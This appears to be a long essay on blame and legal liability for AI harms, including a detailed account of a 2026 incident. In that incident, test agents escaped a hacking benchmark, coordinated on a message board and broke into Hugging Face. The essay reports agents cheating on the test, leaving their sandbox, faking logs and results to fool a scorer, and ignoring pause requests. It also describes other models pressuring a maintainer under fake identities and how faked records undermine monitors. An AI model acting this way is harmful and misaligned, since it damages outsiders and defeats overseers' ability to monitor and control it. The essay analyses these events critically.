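Molnar suspects that companies blame spectacular harm on autonomous systems, but this matters only if other people accept the excuse. Arguably they sometimes should, because it may be unjust to blame an AI system's makers for behaviour that nobody could have predicted or prevented, even if that conclusion suits the makers. Psychologists have tested whether people do accept the excuse by describing an AI system in different ways and asking who is at fault.

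### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is to blame. He started from the usual principle that blame requires knowledge and control, including a free choice between alternatives.

The principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who operates it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

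Matthias argues that learning systems take control away from both the manufacturer and the operator. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error in it, but an engineer who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. If the system also learns by trial and error while in use, it has to make mistakes to improve, so the engineer can't remove them all in advance. The operator may be unable to supervise the system because it is too fast or too well informed, or because supervision costs too much. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from traffic in the building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted that particular delay.

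Society could avoid the problem by refusing to use such machines, but Matthias thinks most citizens would not accept this, because simpler programs that engineers can fully check cannot do jobs such as automated medical diagnosis. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. This leaves a gap in responsibility, because it would be unjust to blame someone who lacked that control.

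The argument is more than 20 years old. Its point about neural networks that nobody can interpret still applies to the largest models, but its point about systems that keep learning while in use applies less well. Most chatbots keep the same weights after release, so a developer can test the model its customers will use, although the model's behaviour will still depend on instructions and documents the developer has never seen.

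### Releasing an unpredictable system is a choice

The main reply to Matthias is that someone decided to release the system and may deserve blame for doing so. The lift's manufacturer chose to sell a lift that would sometimes strand people, even though it did not choose to strand the executive. Similarly, a man who throws bricks off a roof without looking is still to blame if he hits someone, even though he can't predict whom he will hit.

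Matthias anticipated the reply in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it had not properly advertised their dangers. He calls this a different point, however, and suggests that there may have been no safe alternative. The point does not seem so different, because people who have been harmed usually want to know whether anyone should have acted otherwise. Managers who approve a sale after seeing the test results have both the control and the knowledge that Matthias requires. He also objects that statistics about how well most lifts perform cannot guarantee how a particular one will perform. That is true, but people blame drunk drivers for taking a risk even though an accident is not certain.

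Some of the lack of control that Matthias describes is also the result of decisions. When he writes that supervision may be impossible for economic reasons, he means that it would cost more than somebody wants to pay. The managers in the hospital example made that kind of decision when they dropped the nightly check. Matthias's claim that society can't do without learning machines is more plausible for some machines than for others. Most families could manage without the robot dog he imagines, which learns to gallop because this saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

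The reply does not close the gap completely, because some risks are worth taking. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, and it would be odd to blame them for a particular false alarm. There may also be no one to blame if a developer tests carefully and discloses the faults it finds, but the system then causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Such cases should become rarer as incidents accumulate. The developer of the first agent to break out of a test environment may be able to say that it was surprised, but that will be much harder to say once several others have done the same.

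### The moral crumple zone and the accountability sink

A different worry is that someone who does deserve blame escapes it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one version of this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a passenger who shouts at the employee beside an airline's kiosk because her flight is cancelled, although the employee had nothing to do with the cancellation.

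The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that leaves nobody in an organisation answerable for a decision. A rule or a computer produces the decision, the staff the public can reach cannot change it, and the people who wrote the rule never hear the complaint. An opinion article in The Contrarian calls superintelligent AI the ultimate accountability sink, because talk about what the technology might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are doing now. The article accuses OpenAI of presenting the attack on Hugging Face as the discovery of a mysterious creature instead of admitting to a crime committed with a weapon it had made.

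In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person gets too much blame, whereas in an accountability sink, no one has to answer. A cancelled flight can involve both, if the passenger shouts at an employee and the managers who cancelled the flight never hear the complaint. Fixing one problem can create the other. For example, a company could remove an accountability sink by appointing a junior employee to approve everything an AI system does. If she has 30 seconds for each decision and no authority to stop the system, the company has created a moral crumple zone. Laws that require human oversight carry this risk unless they also require that overseers have the time and power to intervene. The EU's rule that overseers be competent covers only part of that.

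An attempt to create an accountability sink can also fail. In 2020 Stanford Medical Center gave early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and staff working from home were on the list. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts that the centre's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested. Some chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them", so they seem to have blamed both the algorithm and the people in charge.

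### What happens to blame in experiments

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait generated by an algorithm for $432,500, having advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that selected, printed and marketed the picture, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently reused with small changes.

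Epstein and colleagues based an experiment on this case, with about 320 online participants. Some read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted for itself. Participants who read the "agent" version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. Judging from the reported statistics, each of these ratings moved by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The pattern was the same whether the picture had sold at a prestigious auction or had led to a fine for breaking copyright law.

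The artist in this story is the AI system's user, and the technologist is its developer. Describing the system as an agent therefore moved blame from the user to the developer, the opposite of what critics of such language usually fear. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that humanising AI "leads to problems in assigning responsibility". His claim is broader than the result, since only some of the people involved were assigned less responsibility. The experiment also did not include a company among the parties participants could hold responsible.

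In Joo's first study, 180 participants read about wrongs based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8 percent to the AI, 40 percent to the programmer and 35 percent to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility and the company less, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

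In Joo's second study, with 163 participants, half of the descriptions gave the AI a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. Participants rated each party's fault separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. The humanlike description raised the AI's average rating from 2.4 to 3.0 and did not lower any other party's. The company's rose from 5.6 to 6.0, a change small enough to be chance.

Joo's third study, with 101 participants, again asked people to divide 100 percent of the blame, this time for an AI showing violent videos to a three-year-old. Some participants also read that the AI was called Tony and liked playing the guitar. Among them, the AI's share was higher (10.2 percent rather than 5.8) and the company's was lower (23.2 percent rather than 29.5), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This is the best experimental evidence that humanlike language helps companies, but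 it is weak. Because the shares had to add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. The drop in the company's share was also barely significant (p = 0.045) on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied how people react when an algorithm takes over a job from a human. In most of their eight studies, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had given female applicants low ratings. In the second study, with 770 participants after exclusions, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm had given the ratings and 73 when the specialist had, a difference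 of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants were less likely to think that prejudice had motivated the algorithm than the specialist, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

Lower outrage at the discrimination did not always mean lower outrage at the company. In the third study, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were angrier with a company that used an algorithm than with one that used a person. Afterwards, they were about equally angry with both. In the sixth study, some participants learned that the algorithm came from a software firm known for treating women badly, and they were as outraged as if a man had rated the applicants. People can evidently consider who made an algorithm when they judge its discrimination, provided they know something about the makers.

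Bigman and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. In their seventh study, 737 participants read about the same hiring algorithm, described either as a mathematical tool or as something "just like a human being" with its own tastes. Participants who read the humanlike description saw the algorithm as more prejudiced, but they were no more outraged overall. Outrage averaged 52 out of 100 in both groups. The researchers suggest that seeing more prejudice increased outrage, while people's tendency to trust and forgive humanlike machines reduced it by a similar amount.

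In the eighth study, 225 men rated the company's legal liability, which averaged 49 out of 100 when the algorithm discriminated and 67 when the specialist did (d = 0.61). According to *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022), a report on the research, Bigman was concerned that companies could use algorithms to shield themselves from blame. That concern is reasonable, but the question was about intentional discrimination, and participants had just read that the law required proof of intent, so anyone who thought an algorithm can't be prejudiced would have had good reason to rate the company lower.

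| Experiment | What varied | The AI | The company | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, study 2 | "Agent" or "tool" | More responsibility | Not included | Developer more, user less |
| Joo, study 2 | Humanlike or plain AI, separate ratings | More blame | No clear change | No clear change for the programmer |
| Joo, study 3 | Humanlike or plain AI, shares of 100 percent | More blame | Less blame | No clear change for the programmer or the team running the AI |
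| Bigman and colleagues, study 7 | Humanlike or "tool" | No change in outrage at its discrimination | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bigman and colleagues, study 8 | Algorithm or human employee | Seen as less prejudiced than the employee | Less liable | Not measured |

Only the last row compares a machine with a person. The other four compare different descriptions of the AI. A company received less blame in only one of these, and only when participants had to divide a fixed total of blame. Research on self-driving cars is also mixed. Epstein and colleagues cite a study in which people found it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, while Joo cites others that link greater automation to more blame for manufacturers and governments.

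These experiments may understate how well the excuse works outside the laboratory, because the questionnaires listed people whom participants could blame, and news stories don't usually come with such a list. Christie's publicity left Barrat out, but participants in the experiment based on his case knew that a technologist was involved and held that person partly responsible. The experiments also asked about hiring tools, recommendation software and image generators, and people might react differently to an agent that takes hundreds of steps and gets around a safeguard.

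Users may have more reason than bystanders to blame AI. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people held AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. If managers do the same, they may sincerely believe that AI is responsible for their company's wrongdoing, even when outsiders don't.

### Employees are agents too

In Bigman's eighth study, participants held the company more liable for the conduct of a human resources specialist than for that of an algorithm. The specialist was clearly an agent with his own intentions, so if agency alone excused an organisation, participants should have held the company less liable for his conduct than for the algorithm's.

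Calling an AI system an agent doesn't have to shift blame away from the company that uses it. Employees are agents too, and the law generally holds a company responsible for what they do on the job. The company chooses them, gives them tasks and access, and profits from their work. If a nightclub's doorman beats up a customer, the nightclub can't escape responsibility by arguing that he acted of his own free will. Companies also select, equip and profit from AI agents. In some ways they have more control over an AI agent than over an employee, since they can run it through thousands of tests before giving it real work and can switch it off.

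A company that says "the agent acted on its own" is making a different claim from one that says "we could not have known", and only the second claim is an excuse. The first may even weaken that excuse, because companies sell AI agents on the promise that they will work without supervision. A company that has advertised this can hardly be surprised when an agent does something nobody told it to do.

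The comparison with employees has limits. A doorman can lose his job, pay damages or go to prison, and the prospect may restrain him. An AI agent can't be punished or pay damages, so blaming it has no consequences for anyone. This is the best reason to worry about results like those of Joo's third study, even though the AI's share of the blame there was small. Employers also tend to escape responsibility when an employee does something entirely unrelated to the job, and AI companies will probably ask courts for a similar exception.

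### Should journalists stop writing "rogue"?

In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists against humanlike descriptions of AI, saying these systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli supports the warning in her Columbia Journalism Review advice column, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). She argues that journalists who borrow companies' humanlike language add to a problem the companies created, because it hides the flaws that people designed into the systems.

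Navaroli compares the agents in the Hugging Face attack with a young relative of hers who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without asking an adult. The child knew from an earlier holiday that the password required only a surname and a room number. Navaroli writes that nobody would say the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence. The comparison is a good criticism of inflated language, but it doesn't show that agency is the wrong idea. The child had a goal, worked out how to reach it and acted without permission. An adult could accept all that and still ask why the hotel's password was so weak and who was supposed to be watching the child.

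Calling an AI system "rogue" implies that it did something its developer or user had not authorised, that nobody directed the individual steps, that it was rebelling, and perhaps that nobody could have stopped it. The first two claims can be true and important, and a journalist can check them against logs and instructions. The third attributes a motive that the evidence seldom establishes, and the fourth is what a company's lawyers would like readers to assume. The advice to drop the word is therefore sound, as long as the reporter still states the claims that are true.

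Reporters may replace "rogue" with less dramatic words such as "glitch" or "software failure", which can be less accurate. A reader who learns only that OpenAI had a security failure would not know that, according to METR, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That detail affects the remedy needed, because better passwords won't help much if nobody can trust the logs. Bland words don't make companies more accountable either, since a glitch also sounds like nobody's fault.

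Calling AI a tool can also shift blame. In Epstein's experiment, participants who read the "tool" version held the user more responsible and the developer less. One experiment about art is weak evidence for how people read news about hacking, and none of these studies tested the word "rogue". But if the result carries over, journalists who avoid agent language to hold AI companies accountable may lead readers to blame the companies' customers instead.

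The Associated Press's list would be more useful if it also covered who deployed the system, what they allowed it to do and which safeguard failed. In the hospital example, "Rogue AI deletes 3,000 patients' records" and "Clerk uses scheduling tool to delete 3,000 records" both leave out the software company and the managers, and the second also gives no hint of the stolen password. A better headline would be "AI agent with access to every patient's file deletes 3,000 records", and the first paragraph should report who gave it that access and what the clerk told it to do.

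## Was the 2026 attack on Hugging Face a loss of control or a company's failure?

Journalists covering the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had to choose which facts to put in the headline. Hundreds of AI agents had hacked the company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with safeguards switched off, and had taken more than a week to find out where they had gone.

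Most of the evidence comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices.

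### What OpenAI asked for and what the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only that weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another method. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard problems and collaborate with other agents.

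Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Agents that got stuck left their test environment, reached the internet and began helping each other through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

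None of this improved the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that they were looking for solutions to copy. Either way, they were trying to cheat on the test, which their instructions prohibited.

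### Switched-off safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI's customers normally use its models with several protections in place. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. The agents in ExploitGym had none of these. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the classifiers, because the test couldn't measure how well a model attacks if they blocked its attempts. But without the other protections, the isolation of the test environment was the main safeguard for everyone outside it, and OpenAI had signs well before the attack that the isolation was failing.

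| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
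| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out | It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the announcement | As a Hugging Face customer, it asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
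| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

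METR can't confirm most of this timeline, because OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside the scope of the review. The evidence that OpenAI was careless therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. That makes the unflattering parts easy to believe, but outsiders can't tell whether the company left out anything worse.

The evidence about the agents is more independent, but it also has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. It didn't pay METR, but it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. METR warns that it cannot rule out that Sol misled them.

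### A warning shot, sloppy engineering or an advertisement?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world, and says that agents without proper safeguards can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This combines the two headlines but doesn't mention whose job it was to provide the safeguards, and a warning to the world is less embarrassing for OpenAI than a lapse at one company. But one of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called the incident a major warning shot.

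Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that people should now take loss of control seriously (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). He pointed out that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack and it did real harm.

In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defends the same reading against Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who had said the models didn't go rogue because they never developed an agenda of their own. Häggström largely accepts Buckley's account of the events but thinks his conclusion is falsely reassuring. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system causes a catastrophe by pursuing only its goal of making paperclips. By Buckley's standard, that system wouldn't be rogue either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI system without malice must be safe, but it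 doesn't address who let the attack happen.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks that question matters most. She called the attack a story about OpenAI's "lack of responsibility" and its neglect of basic engineering. In her view, describing the models as autonomous lets the company escape blame and makes its products look unstoppable. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement". She thinks OpenAI described a failure of its own controls in a tone of awe, not that it staged the attack. Her argument has some support in OpenAI's later account, where the company praises the agents' "interesting and exemplary behaviors" on the message board.

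Some people suspected a publicity stunt, an idea that Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls ridiculous. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, but the evidence supports its view. OpenAI shut down the research model, delayed other training and faced a possible police investigation, which are serious consequences to accept for publicity. The publicity was also bad, with Jake Williams, a security researcher whom Kahn and Forlini quote, asking why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

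Klonick's larger worry is that the loss-of-control framing leads legislators to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu argued that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". Klonick objects that a switch would not fix a company that misconfigures its own tests. The timeline supports her, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June and advised against doing so. However, the bill, which talk of rogue AI helped to produce, also addresses companies' conduct. It would make large developers report safety incidents, which Klonick lists among the better remedies.

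The agents' cooperation led to talk of AI "civilizations", which Christian Catalini objected to in an essay by Robert Hart in The Verge. METR describes an elaborate division of labour. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. But agents also ignored requests to pause, disrupted each other's work and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. Much of the activity stopped on 12 July, when a large share of the agents shut down at the same time. OpenAI had trained its models to work in groups, which may explain much of the cooperation, and METR warns that its AI tools may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Catalini's objection seems sound, because "civilization" implies a lasting society and obscures that one company launched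 all the agents.

### Did anyone tell the agents to attack?

No human told the agents to hack Hugging Face. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the hacking was a legitimate part of its task, though it checked only a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Many agents wrote that it was not. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human.

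This evidence counts against some early dismissals, such as the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport's argument in July that there was no rogue agent, because these systems are built to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers. He was right that OpenAI had built a system to hack, but its instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one program, and Hugging Face wasn't part of the exercise.

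Khlaaf's claim that the models had no autonomy is also too strong if autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. Neither report can settle the harder question of whether the agents had intentions, because a model's written reasoning helps predict what it will do next but doesn't prove that it wants anything.

OpenAI's training had encouraged the habits behind the attack, although the company didn't want them. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

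The misuse framing explains little here, because no outsider misused anything. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and was the only user. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Kate Crawford has described "accountability laundering", in which designers, deployers and users all say that they don't yet know who is responsible. Because OpenAI held all three roles, it could pass the blame only to its own agents.

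### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that 700 agents would organise themselves to attack Hugging Face in particular.

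But each part of the combination was visible beforehand. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible and, as Newport points out, had reported that agents often succeeded through a weakness other than the assigned one. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist, and its staff had traced activity to a message board on 27 June. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in this test had seized control of one of its own systems, so it could foresee harm to others without knowing whom the agents would attack next.

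Newport cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a "breakaway hacking incident" as it adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, and that the attack did not surprise its staff. If that is true, OpenAI foresaw almost exactly what happened. But OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention commercial pressure as a cause, and METR's review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the claim still rests on a newspaper's account of what insiders said.

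### Would ordinary precautions have stopped it?

Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the attack is too confident, because the agents exploited flaws that the software's maker didn't know about and so couldn't have fixed. But careful engineers assume any single barrier may fail and put independent ones behind it. OpenAI now says the same in its report, and after the attack it cut these tests off from the network much more thoroughly.

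OpenAI's own estimates suggest that precautions it already had, or could soon build, would have made a large difference:

- Its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
- The second model that reviews risky actions for customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the transcripts it tested.
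- With the instructions and software that customers' models use, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI has an interest in these figures because they reassure its customers, and it calls some of the experiments preliminary. But the figures also damage OpenAI, because they imply that it protected its ordinary products better than its most dangerous tests. The simplest precautions required no technology. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June, or kept it closed in July until someone understood what the message board meant.

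Before the August reports, Klonick wrote that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The reports support a more precise version of her charge. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had got out by one route. It closed that route and, two days later, restarted the tests.

None of these precautions would have removed the models' tendency to cheat, and some may work less well in future. Monitoring depends on accurate records, and the agents put much effort into falsifying theirs. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed never affected the logs that its monitors use. However, METR found faked results in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, although all of them looked like small tests of the method. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use records other than those transcripts. The agents almost always faked results to fool the automated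 scorer rather than people, but the same method could be used to fool people.

### Blame, and why both descriptions can be true

The reports show that nobody ordered the attack, that OpenAI had good reason to expect this general kind of trouble, and that ordinary precautions would probably have protected Hugging Face. They don't settle how much blame OpenAI deserves, which depends partly on whether it is acceptable to expose strangers to risk in order to measure how dangerous a model is. Such tests benefit the public, because a developer that never ran them would have to release models without knowing what they could do. But Hugging Face bore some of the risk without agreeing to it.

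Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither remark rules out carelessness. Regulators and courts have since taken up the legal questions.

It is also unclear who within OpenAI is to blame. The easiest person to criticise is whoever was on call on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. That person could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for leaders who had never planned for the decision. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test, which suggests that these rules were unclear before.

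Platformer argues that the attack shows both that AI companies do not fully control their models and that they can still be responsible for what the models do. The two descriptions conflict only if "loss of control" also means that nobody could have prevented the loss, which is not part of Hobbhahn's version.

As in the hospital example, whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. For several days OpenAI could neither predict nor steer its agents, which meets the developer-centred definition that Uuk and colleagues use. The attack falls well short of the catastrophic scenario in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control within weeks and with tolerable losses. The lack of control was also partly passive, since people who could have intervened in June decided that they didn't need to.

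### An industrial accident

In *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, avoids choosing between loss of control and company failure by comparing the attack to a leak from a chemical plant. Governments regulate such plants because a toxic cloud can drift over people who never signed a contract with the owner. He contrasts this with the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers whose owners had at least chosen the software. Mogull overstates the case when he says Hugging Face had no relationship with OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, but selling a company a service doesn't mean accepting the risk of its experiments.

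The comparison with chemical accidents is useful in practice because inspectors study both the chemistry and the management, without having to choose which to blame. When a reaction runs out of control because a company neglected its cooling system, they usually hold the operator responsible for a hazard it chose to work with. Toner made the same comparison when she proposed on-site supervision of AI companies.

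The comparison with industrial accidents also has weaknesses. "Accident" can suggest that nobody was at fault, although inquiries into industrial accidents often find that somebody was. More importantly, an AI agent can search for weaknesses in safeguards, which a chemical leak can't do. Safety engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail by chance, but such estimates are unreliable when an agent is looking for a way through. AI companies therefore need to plan for an intelligent opponent, as computer security specialists do, as well as adopt industrial safety practices.

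In many countries, official investigators of air crashes and chemical explosions can demand evidence, whereas METR's team came at OpenAI's invitation, with limits on what it could examine and publish. METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, though it stands by its conclusions. It has separately called for fuller inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. Such inquiries could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

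### Other agents, other testers

Anthropic and Meta have had incidents like OpenAI's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had misconfigured those tests. Mogull writes that Meta then disclosed that one of its models had reached another company's systems through a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm.

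Ahmed reports a similar incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Agents running on the model created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

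So many incidents in a few months seem to suggest a technical problem, because several models that competing developers had trained separately attacked outsiders during tests. The British case strengthens this argument because the tester was a government body with no product to rush to market, although commercial pressure may have affected how Anthropic trained the model.

The same list also suggests an industry-wide failure of care. Accounts of both the Anthropic and Meta incidents mention misconfiguration, which is a human error. Ahmed reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth said Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". If Seth is right, those agents may have followed their orders against the wrong targets. That would be a very different failure from OpenAI's, where agents wrote that an attack was outside their task and carried on. Treating all these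 cases as one pattern can hide that difference.

OpenAI's follow-up experiment helps to separate the two explanations. When the company ran similar models on the same tasks with better instructions and software, they attacked infrastructure far less often. This suggests that much of the danger depends on how carefully a company sets up its tests. But the models could still attack, and a tendency that falls a hundredfold can still cause harm when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July. Recurrence therefore supports both explanations. The two problems also make each other worse, because a model that keeps searching for a way around its limits can turn a small lapse by its testers into a break-in at another organization.

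## Who is legally responsible when an AI system acts beyond its instructions?

Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, so a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face has to name a person or a company. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, told a Washington panel that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

What the lawyers must prove depends on the claim. Some claims require carelessness, others a defective product or a hazardous activity, and most hacking laws require someone who meant to break in. A company that says it lost control of its agents may therefore defeat one claim and nearly concede another. Courts have yet to fully test how these laws apply to AI, according to McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*

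### "The AI did it" as a defence

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars.

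The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), expects American courts to reach the same result. But the case is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer to the kind of question Air Canada had deployed it to answer, whereas OpenAI's agents left their task to do something else.

California has put a similar rule into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

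General principles of agency law support the same conclusion. According to Dickinson Wright, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not a legal agent. On this view, a company whose software acts beyond its instructions can't rely on the exception that protects employers when employees do something unrelated to their jobs.

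The table sets out four kinds of civil claim against a company whose AI system has acted beyond its instructions.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Effect of "we lost control" |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless and caused foreseeable harm | Helps if nobody had reason to expect it; hurts if there were warnings |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An exceptionally dangerous activity caused the harm | Hurts, because the rule exists for dangers that escape |
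| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Usually hurts, because a product that ignores instructions looks defective |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | Hurts, especially if it keeps happening |

### Negligence

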